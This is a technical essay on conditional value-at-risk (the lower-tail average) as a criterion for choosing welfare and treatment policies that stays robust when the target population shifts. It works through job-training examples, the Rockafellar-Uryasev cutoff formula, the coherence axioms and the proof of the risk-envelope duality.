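# Conditional value-at-risk as a distributionally robust welfare criterion

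## Choosing a policy when the population may change

Conditional value-at-risk (CVaR), or the lower-tail average, is the mean outcome of the worst-off part of a group, for instance the poorest tenth. People in finance use it to measure how much a portfolio loses on its worst days. More recently, economists and statisticians have used it as a welfare criterion, a score that ranks policies by how well people fare under them. They use it to choose policies, such as which patients should get a drug or which unemployed people should get training. The criterion is distributionally robust, meaning that the score remains a guarantee even if the people who live under the policy differ, within limits, from the people in the data.

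One example illustrates most of the ideas. A city office runs job training for people on welfare. Before deciding whether to train an applicant, the office knows a few facts about her: whether she has a high school diploma, how many children she has, and what she earned in each of the last four quarters. Statisticians call these facts covariates and write them $X$. The treatment is whether the office trains her ($A=1$) or not ($A=0$). A year later, the office looks up her earnings, the outcome $Y$.

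She has two *potential outcomes*: $Y(1)$, what she would earn after the training, and $Y(0)$, what she would earn without it. The effect of training on her is the difference between them, and nobody will ever observe it, because she can't both take the course and skip it. The office sees only the outcome that goes with the treatment she got, $Y = A\,Y(1) + (1-A)\,Y(0)$. (This notation already assumes that her earnings don't depend on who else trains. Hotz, Imbens and Mortimer (2005), in *Predicting the efficacy of future training programs using past experiences*, compared four such programmes from the 1980s. They set the problem aside, but warn that training everyone eligible may work differently from training a few.)

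A *policy* $\pi$ is a rule that turns covariates into a decision. People with covariates $x$ get training if $\pi(x)=1$ and don't if $\pi(x)=0$. For example, "train anyone who has earned nothing for a year" is a policy. A person's outcome under the policy is $Y(\pi)$, which equals $Y(1)$ if the policy gives her training and $Y(0)$ otherwise. To compare policies, the office needs to know the distribution of $Y(\pi)$ in the population, even for policies that nobody has tried.

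### What past records can reveal

Comparing trained people with untrained people can be badly misleading. Suppose caseworkers tend to send the keenest applicants on the course. Keen people find work more easily anyway, so the trained group would earn more even if the course taught nothing. Keenness is a confounder because it affects both the treatment and the outcome.

To get past this, researchers usually assume *unconfoundedness*, which means that among people with the same covariates, treatment is as good as random. *Comparing Experimental and Nonexperimental Methods* (2024) reviews four decades of debate over whether ordinary records can reproduce the results of a job-training experiment, and it treats the assumption as central to modern methods. Assigning training by lottery makes the assumption true by design, but researchers using ordinary records have to hope that the covariates include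 everything caseworkers based their decisions on, and no test on those records can confirm this.

Researchers also need *overlap*, meaning that people of every kind had some chance of training and some chance of going without. If the office never trained anyone over sixty, we can't learn from its records what training would do for a person of sixty-five. Overlap is usually stated in terms of the *propensity score* $e(x)=\Pr(A=1\mid X=x)$, the probability that a person with covariates $x$ gets the treatment. It requires $e(x)$ to stay between $\kappa$ and $1-\kappa$ for some $\kappa>0$. Rosenbaum and Rubin (1983), in *The central role of the propensity score in observational studies*, showed that adjusting for this single number is enough to remove the bias due to all the observed covariates, but this does not address bias from keenness if nobody recorded it.

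With both assumptions in hand, the office can work out what would happen under any policy. Take the people with covariates $x$ who got training. By unconfoundedness, their earnings have the same distribution as $Y(1)$ has among everyone with covariates $x$:

$$\Pr(Y(1)\le y\mid X=x)=\Pr(Y\le y\mid X=x,\,A=1).$$

The untrained people with covariates $x$ give the distribution of $Y(0)$ in the same way. For each $x$, we take the distribution for the treatment that the policy assigns, then average over the population's covariates to get the distribution of $Y(\pi)$.

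Weighting gives the same result. If the office trained one in five of the applicants without a diploma, then under a policy that trains all of them, each woman trained from that group counts five times, for herself and for the four who were not trained. *Policy Learning with α-Expected Welfare* (Fan, Qi and Xu, 2025) relies on the fact that weighting recovers the whole distribution of outcomes and not only its mean, which matters to anyone who cares about the worst-off.

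### The mean-optimal policy

The standard next step is to maximize the average. Kitagawa and Tetenov (2017), in *Who should be treated?*, call their version *empirical welfare maximization*. The researcher first fixes a *policy class* $\Pi$, the set of rules on the table. For each rule she computes

$$\widehat W(\pi)=\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^{n}\frac{\mathbf 1\{A_i=\pi(X_i)\}}{\Pr(A=A_i\mid X=X_i)}\,Y_i ,$$

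and she picks the rule with the highest value. Only people whose actual treatment agrees with the rule contribute to the sum, each with the weight described above.

A policy class is needed because the best conceivable rule is often impractical. Such a rule might offer training to people aged 34 but not to people aged 35, for no reason a legislature could defend. Real classes tend to consist of eligibility scores with a threshold or short decision trees that a clerk can follow, perhaps with a cap on the number of participants.

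A learned policy's *regret* is how far its true mean falls short of the best mean in the class. Kitagawa and Tetenov prove that, with known propensity scores, bounded outcomes and a class that isn't too rich, average regret shrinks at least as fast as one over the square root of the sample size. They also prove that no method can guarantee a faster rate across all the distributions they allow. Athey and Wager (2017), in *Efficient Policy Learning*, get the same rate in large samples when the researcher has to estimate the propensity scores.

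But the policy with the highest mean can make the poorest people worse off. Suppose 1,000 people in a town apply for training, and the law lets the office train everyone or no one. Of the applicants, 800 had a job recently and would earn $10,000 next year without training and $11,000 with it. The other 200 have been out of regular work for years. They would earn $4,000 from odd jobs without training but only $2,500 with it, because the course takes up months they would have spent on those jobs. Training everyone raises average earnings from $8,800 to $9,300, so it is the mean-optimal policy, but it cuts the income of the poorest fifth of applicants by more than a third.

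Fan and colleagues describe the same pattern with a diabetes drug that helps the low-risk majority and harms high-risk patients. They link the harm to restricted policy classes, and the town example supports this: if the office could train only the recently employed, it would, and nobody would lose. People at the bottom can also miss out without being harmed. In their second example, a mean-optimal policy favours high school graduates with short spells of unemployment and leaves out less educated people who would also have gained a lot.

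Defenders of the mean can reply, as Kitagawa and Tetenov point out, that $Y$ need not be dollars. If the office averages a concave function of income, an extra dollar counts for more when it goes to a poor person, so the criterion becomes averse to inequality. In the invented town, averaging the logarithm of earnings reverses the decision, and the office trains no one. This seems a fair answer, though somebody still has to choose the function.

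The function also leaves a separate problem unsolved, because the average is still taken over the people in the study. Kitagawa and Tetenov explicitly assume that the *target population*, where the policy will apply, has the same distribution as the *study population*, which produced the data. Opocher (2026), in *Producing Policy Recommendations*, lists this among the implicit assumptions of mainstream work on policy choice. Much depends on this assumption, since by Opocher's count 321 of 471 empirical papers in the American Economic Association's journals from 2015 to 2025 made at least one policy recommendation.

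### How the target population can differ

The population studied can differ from the population a policy will serve for many ordinary reasons. *Externally Valid Policy Choice* (Adjaho and Christensen, 2022) mentions experiments on unrepresentative groups, experimental conditions unlike those of real life, and delay. Its application is a business-training experiment with women who run firms in rural Kenya. The experimenters tracked profits for four years, so a government that acts on the results is using evidence at least four years old. *Distributionally-Robust Policy Learning with Observational Data* (Mandal, 2026) gives the example of welfare programmes designed in one set of counties and then rolled out in others.

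Statisticians describe such a change precisely with the *density ratio*, the weight the target population gives a case divided by the weight the study population gives it. If this ratio depends only on the covariates, the change is a *covariate shift*. The mix of people differs, but people with the same covariates have the same chances of each outcome in both populations. The programmes that Hotz and colleagues compared differed in this way. In Arkansas about 16% of the women had a job in any given quarter before the study began, compared with as many as 30% in Baltimore.

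A covariate shift can turn a good policy into a bad one. If a second town adopts the invented town's policy of training everyone, but only 300 of its 1,000 applicants had a job recently, average earnings there fall from $5,800 to $5,050. The policy pays off only where at least 60% of applicants had a job recently.

This problem would disappear if the policy class allowed training only the recently employed. That rule makes the better choice for each kind of person, so it is also better for any mixture of them. In *Learning Optimal Distributionally Robust Individualized Treatment Rules*, Mo, Qi and Liu (2020) make the general point that when the rules are unrestricted, the best one stays best under any covariate shift. The problem arises when the policy class excludes that rule.

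An *outcome shift*, which machine-learning researchers call concept drift, is a change in outcomes among people with the same covariates. Hotz and colleagues imagine a programme that starts in a farming economy and then moves to a more urban one. Two women with identical records may get different results from the same course because employers in the two places want different skills. Suppose that employers in the invented town stop hiring for the skill the course teaches, so that the recently employed earn $9,500 after it instead of $11,000. The mix of applicants hasn't changed, but training only the recently employed, which had looked safe, now lowers the average from $8,800 to $8,400.

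Wang, Ren and colleagues (2024) explain in *Distributionally Robust Policy Learning under Concept Drifts* that a researcher can often get the covariates of the target population beforehand, so she can measure a covariate shift and correct for it by reweighting the data. But she has no outcomes from that population, so she can't measure an outcome shift and has to rely on a worst-case calculation.

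Hotz and colleagues tested how well the correction works on real programmes by comparing the control groups at four sites. Women in these groups got no services, so the training couldn't have caused any differences between the groups. The researchers matched women across sites on personal characteristics and past earnings, and adjusted for local employment and wages. This removed many of the differences among women who had worked in the previous year. It did less well among women who hadn't, and the researchers found some evidence that the cause was something the records didn't capture. Presumably these women also had the poorest prospects, so the correction was least reliable for the women a mistake would hurt most.

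### Planning for the worst population in a set

A researcher who can't know the target population may still be able to say roughly how far it could lie from the study population. The collection of populations she considers possible is the *uncertainty set* $\mathcal Q$. She can then score each policy by the lowest mean outcome it would have anywhere in the set, and choose the policy with the best score:

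$$\max_{\pi\in\Pi}\;\min_{Q\in\mathcal Q}\;\mathbb E_Q[Y(\pi)],$$

where $\mathbb E_Q$ is the average over population $Q$. Adjaho and Christensen describe this as a game. The policymaker picks a policy, and then an adversary, by convention "nature", picks the population in which that policy does worst. Nobody has to believe in a malicious nature for this to be useful. If the real target population is anywhere in the set, the policy's mean there can't be lower than its score.

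Suppose the office must again train everyone or no one, and thinks that the share of recently employed applicants could be anything from 50% to 90%. Under either policy, average earnings are lowest when the share is 50%. They are then $6,750 if everyone trains and $7,000 if no one does, so the office trains no one. If it can narrow the range to 70% to 90%, the lowest average earnings are $8,450 with training and $8,200 without, so the office trains everyone.

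The chosen policy depends heavily on the set of populations considered, and researchers don't agree on which set to use. Mo and colleagues let only the covariates change. Wang and colleagues hold the covariates fixed and let outcomes change. They argue that allowing for every joint change of the two can be needlessly conservative, because it guards against populations the researcher has good reason to rule out. Adjaho and Christensen allow both to change, and in effect reply that holding outcomes fixed is itself a strong assumption.

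The lower-tail average belongs to this family. Fan and colleagues propose it out of concern for the people who do worst, and then point out that it is also the lowest mean a policy can have over a particular set of populations around the study population. It therefore accounts for both the worst-off and possible changes in the population, which the mean ignores. In the invented town, the average for the poorest fifth is $4,000 without training and $2,500 with it, so an office using this criterion trains no one.

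## The lower-tail average and how to compute it

The poorest fifth of the invented town was easy to average because it had exactly 200 people, who all earned the same. Averaging is harder with real data, because earnings differ from person to person, a tenth of the sample may come to 37.4 people, and whoever is at the bottom under one policy may be in the middle under another.

### From the quantile to the tail average

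Line up everyone in the population by their outcome under a policy $\pi$, worst first. The *quantile* $q_\pi(t)$ is the outcome of the person who stands a fraction $t$ of the way along the line. More exactly, it is the lowest number $y$ such that at least a fraction $t$ of the people have an outcome of $y$ or less:

$$q_\pi(t)=\inf\{y:\Pr(Y(\pi)\le y)\ge t\}.$$

The median, for example, is $q_\pi(0.5)$. The lower-tail average is the average of all the quantiles from the bottom of the line up to the tail level $\alpha$:

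$$W_\alpha(\pi)=\frac1\alpha\int_0^\alpha q_\pi(t)\,dt .$$

Fan and colleagues use this definition. The integral adds up the outcomes of the worst-off fraction $\alpha$, and dividing by $\alpha$ gives their average. The *cutoff* is $q_\pi(\alpha)$, the quantile at which the worst-off fraction ends.

### Two policies for ten people

Suppose a programme has ten applicants, all equally likely to be drawn, and their earnings next year in thousands of dollars would be

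- 1, 2, 6, 8, 9, 10, 12, 14, 18, 20 under policy A,
- 4, 5, 6, 7, 8, 9, 10, 11, 11, 11 under policy B.

The mean is 10 under A and 8.2 under B, so A is the mean-optimal policy.

For $\alpha=0.25$, the lowest quarter of ten people is 2.5 people, so the calculation counts the two lowest earners in full and the third-lowest at half weight. Each person stands for a tenth of the population, so half a person stands for a twentieth. The lower-tail average is $(1+2+\tfrac12\cdot 6)/2.5=2.4$ under A and $(4+5+\tfrac12\cdot 6)/2.5=4.8$ under B.

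The lists are sorted by earnings and don't identify people, so the person who earns 1 under A might earn 11 under B. The office compares the bottom of one list with the bottom of the other, regardless of who is in each. As Fan and colleagues point out, the worst-off group therefore changes with the policy.

Repeating the calculation at other tail levels gives:

| Tail level $\alpha$ | Policy A | Policy B |
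|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1.0 | 4.0 |
| 0.25 | 2.4 | 4.8 |
| 0.5 | 5.2 | 6.0 |
| 0.7 | 6.86 | 7.0 |
| 0.8 | 7.75 | 7.5 |
| 1 | 10.0 | 8.2 |

Policy B is better than A at tail levels below about 0.733 and worse above that. At $\alpha=0.7$, the seven lowest earners have 48 in total under A and 49 under B. The eighth person earns 14 under A and 11 under B, so adding a fraction $f$ of that person makes the totals equal when $48+14f=49+11f$. This gives $f=\tfrac13$ and $\alpha\approx0.733$. An office that cares about a worst-off group smaller than that share of the population should choose B.

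Both columns rise as $\alpha$ grows. In general, the tail average never falls as $\alpha$ grows, because each person who joins the group is at least as well off as everyone already in it. At $\alpha=1$ the group is the whole population, so the tail average is the ordinary mean. As $\alpha$ shrinks towards 0, the tail average approaches the worst possible outcome, which is 1 under A and 4 under B. In this example it reaches that value at $\alpha=0.1$ and stays there for smaller $\alpha$, since nobody is worse off than the lowest earner. If outcomes have no lower bound, as with a normal distribution, the tail average falls without limit.

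### When many people share the cutoff value

The simpler calculation suggested by the name "conditional value-at-risk", taking the mean outcome of everyone at or below the cutoff, works if no positive fraction of the population shares exactly the same outcome. Otherwise it can be badly wrong, as with earnings, because everyone without a job earns exactly zero.

Suppose the office in the invented town cares about the worst-off 40%, or 400 of the 1,000 applicants. Without training, the 200 long-term unemployed earn $4,000 and the 800 who had a job recently earn $10,000, so the cutoff is $10,000. Everyone earns that or less, so the recipe averages all 1,000 people and returns the ordinary mean, $8,800. With training, the cutoff is $11,000 and the recipe returns $9,300. An office that followed the recipe would train everyone, mistakenly believing that this helped the poorest 40%.

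The correct calculation averages over the 200 long-term unemployed and only 200 of the other 800. It doesn't matter which 200, since those 800 all earn the same. The averages are $7,000 without training and $6,750 with it, so the office should train no one. Counting only the people strictly below the cutoff is also wrong, because they make up a fifth of the town and the average should cover two-fifths.

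Acerbi and Tasche (2002), in *On the coherence of Expected Shortfall*, write the correct calculation as a formula. With $q$ for the cutoff $q_\pi(\alpha)$ and $Y$ for $Y(\pi)$, it is

$$W_\alpha(\pi)=\frac1\alpha\Big\{\mathbb E\big[Y\,\mathbf 1\{Y<q\}\big]+q\,\big(\alpha-\Pr(Y<q)\big)\Big\}.$$

The first term in the braces covers the people strictly below the cutoff. The difference $\alpha-\Pr(Y<q)$ is the share of people still needed to complete the group, each of whom has outcome $q$. Acerbi and Tasche prove that the result always equals the integral of the quantiles. In *Conditional value-at-risk for general loss distributions*, Rockafellar and Uryasev (2002) describe the same step as splitting an atom, which is a single value with positive probability.

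Splitting the lump also keeps the tail average stable when $\alpha$ changes slightly. Under policy A, moving from $\alpha=0.20$ to $\alpha=0.21$ raises the quantile from 2 to 6 but the tail average only from 1.5 to 1.71. Acerbi and Tasche prove that, for any distribution, the tail average never jumps as $\alpha$ changes.

These details also explain why the quantity has so many names. In *Optimization of Conditional Value-at-Risk*, Rockafellar and Uryasev (1999) gave mean excess loss, mean shortfall and tail VaR as other names for CVaR. Three years later, once they had allowed for lumps, they called the average strictly beyond the cutoff "upper CVaR" and the average at or beyond it "lower CVaR", and kept plain "CVaR" for the quantity that splits the lump. Other writers had called the first of these mean shortfall and had suggested tail VaR for the second. Acerbi and Tasche call the quantity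 that splits the lump *expected shortfall*. They avoid the word "conditional" because, when there are lumps, the quantity may not be the mean given any event that depends only on the outcome. Fan and colleagues follow them, and call the quantity α-expected welfare when it measures how people fare. Another name, *average value-at-risk*, describes the integral most directly. Inequality researchers call the integral before the division by $\alpha$ the generalized Lorenz curve.

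Finance papers often measure losses, so larger numbers are worse, and often give the share of the distribution outside the tail rather than the share in it. CVaR "at the 95% level" is then the average loss in the worst 5% of cases.

### The cutoff formula

To estimate the tail average from the outcomes of $n$ people under one policy, Acerbi and Tasche (2001), in *Expected Shortfall*, sort the outcomes, round $n\alpha$ down to a whole number and average that many of the lowest. With ten people and $\alpha=0.25$, this gives 1.5 for policy A instead of 2.4, but the rounding error vanishes as the sample grows.

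Choosing a policy is harder, because every candidate has its own line of people and its own cutoff. Rockafellar and Uryasev found a formula that makes it unnecessary to work out the cutoff first:

$$W_\alpha(\pi)=\max_{\eta}\;V(\eta),\qquad V(\eta)=\eta+\frac1\alpha\,\mathbb E\big[\min(Y(\pi)-\eta,\,0)\big].$$

Here $\eta$ is any trial cutoff. The expectation is the average amount by which people fall short of $\eta$, counting zero for anyone above it. Dividing by $\alpha$ spreads this shortfall over the worst-off group alone. At the best cutoff, the formula equals the lower-tail average.

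To see why, raise $\eta$ by a small amount $\delta$. The first term of $V$ goes up by $\delta$. Each person below $\eta$ is now $\delta$ further below it, so the second term goes down by $\delta$ times the share of people below $\eta$, divided by $\alpha$. Nothing changes for people above $\eta$. So, as long as $\eta$ doesn't fall exactly on a lump, the slope of $V$ is

$$V'(\eta)=1-\frac{\Pr(Y(\pi)<\eta)}{\alpha}.$$

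When less than a fraction $\alpha$ of the people lie below the trial cutoff $\eta$, the slope of $V$ is positive, so raising $\eta$ increases $V$. When more than a fraction $\alpha$ lie below it, the slope is negative. The share below $\eta$ never falls as $\eta$ rises, so $V$ rises to a single peak, perhaps with a flat top, and then falls. The peak is at the cutoff $q$, where the share of people below $\eta$ reaches or jumps past $\alpha$.

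It remains to check the height of the peak. Putting $\eta=q$ into $V$ gives

$$q+\frac1\alpha\Big(\mathbb E\big[Y\,\mathbf 1\{Y<q\}\big]-q\Pr(Y<q)\Big),$$

and moving the lone $q$ inside the bracket turns this into Acerbi and Tasche's formula for the tail average. That completes the proof. In 1999 Rockafellar and Uryasev proved the result only for distributions without lumps. In 2002 they extended it to all distributions with a finite mean, by working out the slopes just to the left and just to the right of $\eta$ separately.

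Under policy A with $\alpha=0.25$, the cutoff is 6. Two people fall short of it, by 5 and by 4, so the expectation is $-0.9$ and $V(6)=6-0.9/0.25=2.4$, as before. Under policy B the shortfalls are 2 and 1, and $V(6)=6-0.3/0.25=4.8$. Other trial cutoffs give lower values. For policy A, $V$ is 2.2 at $\eta=5$ and at $\eta=7$, and only 0.4 at $\eta=10$. A wrong cutoff can therefore understate a policy's lower-tail average but cannot overstate it.

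The best cutoff needn't be unique. With $\alpha=0.5$, exactly five of the ten people under policy A earn 9 or less and the next earns 10, so every $\eta$ from 9 to 10 gives 5.2. In general, the best values run from the lower to the upper $\alpha$-quantile. (Fan and colleagues reverse the two ends, while Acerbi and Tasche give them correctly.) This makes the quantile itself hard to estimate. As more people are drawn at random from policy A's distribution, the sample quantile at $\alpha=0.5$ keeps switching between 9 and 10, but the average of the lower half converges to 5.2.

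Fan and colleagues extend the formula to $\alpha=1$, where $V(\eta)$ is the mean of $\min(Y,\eta)$. This equals the ordinary mean once $\eta$ reaches the highest outcome. If outcomes have no upper bound, no $\eta$ achieves the maximum, but $V(\eta)$ approaches the mean as $\eta$ grows.

The formula is useful mainly because a decision maker can search for the best policy and the best cutoff together, without computing a quantile. Rockafellar and Uryasev, who were choosing portfolios, also showed that with a finite list of possible market outcomes, the search becomes a linear programme, which computers can solve quickly. They add a variable for each outcome to represent its shortfall. Each variable must be at least zero and at least as large as the actual shortfall, and making it any larger would not improve the solution.

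### Why finance wanted a new measure

Banks already had a standard measure of risk, *value-at-risk* (VaR), which is the cutoff with its sign reversed. If a portfolio's 5% VaR is $1 million, it loses more than that on at most 5% of days. According to Rockafellar and Uryasev, regulators had written VaR into industry rules by 2002.

One weakness of value-at-risk is that it doesn't depend on how bad things get beyond the cutoff. In the ten-person example, the 0.25-quantile is 6 under both policies, although the worst-off quarter earn twice as much under B. The same thing happens in an example from Rockafellar and Uryasev, who looked for the best one-day hedge of a portfolio of Japanese shares and options using a single instrument. Two of the hedges, which used different options on shares of the machinery maker Komatsu, had a 5% value-at-risk of −1,200,000, which means a 95% chance of gaining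 at least 1,200,000. In the remaining 5% of cases, the average loss was 363,556 with one option and 593,078 with the other. Acerbi and Tasche remark that a bank using value-at-risk is asking for the *minimum* loss in its worst cases, and they find it strange that this is the usual question when the average loss is more natural to ask about.

Value-at-risk can also rise when an investor spreads her money across assets. Acerbi and Tasche show this with two risky bonds that never default together. Suppose each bond has a 4% chance of default, in which case she loses everything she put into it. If she puts $100 into one bond, her 5% value-at-risk is zero, because she loses money less than 5% of the time. If she puts $50 into each, she has an 8% chance of losing $50, and her value-at-risk is $50. But her average loss in the worst 5% of cases falls from $80 with one bond (4 of the 5 percentage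 points lose $100 and the other loses nothing) to $50 with both.

Artzner, Delbaen and colleagues (1999), in *Coherent Measures of Risk*, answered such problems by setting out four properties that a measure of risk ought to have. They called a measure *coherent* if it has them all. Write $X$ and $Y$ for the profits on two positions and $\rho$ for the measure of risk. In the version that Acerbi and Tasche use, the axioms are:

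- *Monotonicity*: a position that can't lose money has no positive risk. If $X\ge 0$, then $\rho(X)\le 0$.
- *Sub-additivity*: the risk of two positions together is at most the sum of their separate risks, $\rho(X+Y)\le\rho(X)+\rho(Y)$.
- *Positive homogeneity*: doubling a position doubles its risk, and likewise for any factor $h>0$, so $\rho(hX)=h\rho(X)$.
- *Translation invariance*: adding a sure amount of cash $a$ lowers the risk by that amount, $\rho(X+a)=\rho(X)-a$.

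Value-at-risk is not sub-additive. Each of the two $100 bonds has a value-at-risk of zero when held alone, but holding both gives a value-at-risk of $100. Acerbi and Tasche explain that this would worry a regulator because, even if each branch of a bank holds enough capital to cover its own value-at-risk, the total may fall far short of what the whole bank needs.

Expected shortfall satisfies all four axioms. To prove sub-additivity for a sample of equally likely cases, suppose the worst-off group contains $w$ cases, and take the $w$ cases in which the total $X+Y$ is lowest. Their $X$ values add up to at least as much as the $w$ lowest $X$ values, and the same holds for $Y$. The expected shortfall of the total therefore can't exceed the sum of the expected shortfalls of $X$ and $Y$. The simpler recipe, the mean of everything at or below the cutoff, isn't sub-additive. For a single $100 bond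 it averages over all cases and gives a loss of $4, but for the two bonds together it gives $100. When several cases tie at the cutoff, a coherent measure has to count only enough of them to fill the worst-off group.

How much the choice between the cutoff and the tail average matters depends on the shape of the distribution. In a normal distribution, both lie a fixed number of standard deviations below the mean (1.64 and 2.06 for the worst 5%), so they usually lead to the same decision. Rockafellar and Uryasev prove that if losses are normally distributed and the required expected return is high enough to limit the choice of portfolio, minimizing value-at-risk, CVaR or variance gives the same portfolio. Earnings among people on welfare are far from normally distributed, so a policy that maximizes a quantile, as some researchers recommend, can differ considerably from one that maximizes the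 tail average.

The axioms came from banking, but they are also reasonable for welfare. Homogeneity and translation invariance keep the ranking of policies the same if the office counts in euros instead of dollars, or if every applicant gets the same flat grant. For outcomes where more is better, the sub-additivity inequality reverses. If $X$ is a person's wages and $Y$ her benefits, the average total income of the poorest tenth is at least the average of the lowest tenth of wages plus the average of the lowest tenth of benefits. The people with the lowest wages may not be the people with the lowest benefits, so one source of income can partly make up for the other. Artzner and colleagues also show that a coherent measure can be computed as the worst average result over some set of scenarios. For the lower-tail average, these scenarios are the possible target populations.

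## Why the tail average is a worst case over populations

In the example of the ten applicants, again with $\alpha=0.25$, each applicant represents a tenth of the study population. Suppose the office adopts policy A, and an adversary then picks the population that will live under it. The adversary wants to make average earnings as low as possible but can't increase anyone's share of the population to more than $1/\alpha=4$ times its original size.

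Without the rule, the adversary would fill the whole population with copies of the applicant who earns 1. The rule stops her share at 0.4. The adversary gives another 0.4 to the applicant who earns 2, and the remaining 0.2 to the next lowest earner, who earns 6. Average earnings are then

$$0.4\times1+0.4\times2+0.2\times6=2.4,$$

which is exactly policy A's lower-tail average. Under policy B the same procedure gives $0.4\times4+0.4\times5+0.2\times6=4.8$, which is again the lower-tail average.

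The numbers agree because the adversary's problem is the office's calculation in another form. *Robustness and risk management via distributional dynamic programming* (2021) treats the tail average of a finite list as a choice of how much of each person to count. Each amount can't exceed the person's share of the population, the amounts must add up to $\alpha$, and the tail average is the lowest weighted total they can produce, divided by $\alpha$. For policy A the amounts are 0.1, 0.1 and 0.05, and dividing them by 0.25 gives the adversary's shares of 0.4, 0.4 and 0.2. The third-lowest earner, who counted as half a person in the original calculation, gets half the maximum weight because that is all the adversary has left.

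### The risk envelope and the proof

For any target population, let $L$ be the density ratio. In the adversary's population, $L$ is 4 for the two lowest earners, 2 for the third and 0 for the other seven. A set of ratios describes a population only if none is negative and they average 1 over the study population, since otherwise the shares wouldn't add up to one. The adversary's rule adds a cap of $1/\alpha$. The ratios that meet all these conditions form the *risk envelope*:

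$$\mathcal L_\alpha=\Big\{L:\;0\le L\le \tfrac1\alpha,\;\;\mathbb E[L]=1\Big\}.$$

The mean outcome in the target population is $\mathbb E[L\,Y(\pi)]$, because each case from the study population now counts $L$ times. The claim to prove is that

$$W_\alpha(\pi)=\min_{L\in\mathcal L_\alpha}\mathbb E[L\,Y(\pi)].$$

Ang, Sun and Yao (2015) give a short proof for losses in *On the Dual Representation of Coherent Risk Measures*. The proof below adapts theirs to outcomes where larger is better. It shows that no population in the envelope has a mean below the tail average, then gives one whose mean equals it.

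Choose any $L$ in the envelope and any trial cutoff $\eta$, and write $Y$ for $Y(\pi)$. Since the ratios average 1, $\mathbb E[LY]=\eta+\mathbb E[L(Y-\eta)]$. Now ignore everyone above $\eta$. They were adding something positive, so the total can only fall. Then give everyone below $\eta$ the maximum weight. They were adding something negative, so the total can only fall again. This gives

$$\mathbb E[LY]\;\ge\;\eta+\mathbb E\big[L\min(Y-\eta,0)\big]\;\ge\;\eta+\frac1\alpha\,\mathbb E\big[\min(Y-\eta,0)\big]=V(\eta).$$

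The right-hand side is the function from the cutoff formula, and its maximum over $\eta$ is the lower-tail average $W_\alpha(\pi)$. Because the inequality holds for every $\eta$, the mean in the target population is at least $W_\alpha(\pi)$.

To reach that value, the adversary goes up the line from the bottom. With $q$ for the cutoff $q_\pi(\alpha)$, set

$$L^*=\begin{cases}1/\alpha & \text{if } Y<q,\\ c & \text{if } Y=q,\\ 0 & \text{if } Y>q,\end{cases}\qquad c=\frac{1-\Pr(Y<q)/\alpha}{\Pr(Y=q)}.$$

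The number $c$ makes the ratios average 1. (If nobody has an outcome of exactly $q$, the people below it already use up all the weight, and there is no need for $c$.) By the definition of the quantile, at most a fraction $\alpha$ of people lie strictly below $q$ and at least a fraction $\alpha$ lie at or below it, so $c$ is between 0 and $1/\alpha$ and $L^*$ belongs to the envelope. The mean outcome is

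$$\mathbb E[L^*Y]=\frac1\alpha\,\mathbb E\big[Y\,\mathbf 1\{Y<q\}\big]+q\Big(1-\frac{\Pr(Y<q)}\alpha\Big),$$

which is Acerbi and Tasche's formula for the tail average. That finishes the proof. For policy A, $q=6$ and $c=(1-0.2/0.25)/0.1=2$, the ratio the adversary gave the third-lowest earner.

When many people share the cutoff value, more than one population can produce the lowest mean. In the invented town with $\alpha=0.4$ and no training, the cap on the ratio is 2.5. The 200 long-term unemployed make up half of the new population, and the other half has to come from the 800 people who earn $10,000. The adversary can give each of the 800 a ratio of $c=0.625$, or give 200 of them a ratio of 2.5 and drop the other 600. The average is $7,000 either way.

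The proof also lets an analyst check a calculation of the tail average. Any trial cutoff gives a lower bound, and any population in the envelope gives an upper bound. For policy A at $\alpha=0.25$, the cutoff 5 gives 2.2, and a population with shares of 0.3, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.2 for the four lowest earners gives 3.7. The analyst therefore knows, without any optimization, that the tail average lies between 2.2 and 3.7.

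At $\alpha=1$ the cap is 1. Ratios that never exceed 1 but average 1 must all equal 1, so the envelope contains only the study population and the worst mean is the ordinary mean. As $\alpha$ shrinks, the cap rises and the adversary can concentrate the population on fewer people. Ang and colleagues also derive the envelope for the most cautious criterion, which depends only on the worst possible outcome, and it contains every reweighting of the study population. Since every coherent risk measure has such an envelope, Kuhn, Shafiee and Wiesemann (2024), in their survey *Distributionally Robust Optimization*, see a direct link between research on optimizing risk measures and research on planning for the worst of several possible distributions.

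### Every large enough part of the study population

The cap on the density ratio has two other descriptions. Duchi and Namkoong (2018), in *Learning Models with Uniform Performance via Distributionally Robust Optimization*, and Fan and colleagues after them, write the set as a ball around the study population $P$:

$$\Big\{Q:\;D_\infty(Q\,\|\,P)\le\log\tfrac1\alpha\Big\},\qquad D_\infty(Q\,\|\,P)=\operatorname{ess\,sup}\,\log\frac{dQ}{dP}.$$

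Here $dQ/dP$ is the density ratio, and "ess sup" means the largest value, ignoring cases that have probability zero. The radius is 0 at $\alpha=1$, about 1.39 at $\alpha=0.25$ and about 2.30 at $\alpha=0.1$. The word "ball" is a little misleading, because $D_\infty$ isn't a distance. For policy A, the divergence of the adversary's population from the study population is $\log4$, but the divergence in the other direction is infinite, because the adversary's population leaves out seven of the ten applicants.

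Whether a reweighted population is in the set depends only on the largest ratio of new weight to old weight, which can be at most $1/\alpha$. For $\alpha=0.25$, the set includes a population in which a quarter of the people count four times and the rest count zero, but excludes one in which one person in a million counts five times and everyone else keeps almost exactly their old weight.

The other description is easier to picture. A population $Q$ belongs to the set if and only if the study population is a mixture

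$$P=tQ+(1-t)R\qquad\text{with } t\ge\alpha,$$

where $R$ is some other population. In other words, $Q$ is a group that makes up at least a fraction $\alpha$ of the study population, and $R$ is everyone else. One direction is immediate. A group can't contain more people of any kind than the whole population does, so if it makes up a fraction $t$ of the whole, no density ratio exceeds $1/t$, which is at most $1/\alpha$. For the other direction, suppose that no ratio exceeds $1/\alpha$. Then $\alpha Q$ fits inside $P$ everywhere, and the people left over after removing it are the rest of the population.

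In the second town from the earlier example, only 300 of 1,000 applicants had a job recently. All 200 of the first town's long-term unemployed applicants and about 86 of its others form a group with the same mix, about 70% long-term unemployed. This group makes up 28.6% of the first town's applicants, so the second town is in the set for any $\alpha$ up to 0.286. At $\alpha=0.25$, the lower-tail average in the first town is $5,200 without training and $4,200 with it. The second town's averages are higher, at $5,800 and $5,050 respectively.

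Nobody has to know what defines the group. Duchi and Namkoong mention speech recognition that works badly for people with minority accents. Developers who never recorded speakers' accents can't measure the error rate for such a group, but they can still limit the average error in every group that makes up at least a fraction $\alpha$ of the speakers.

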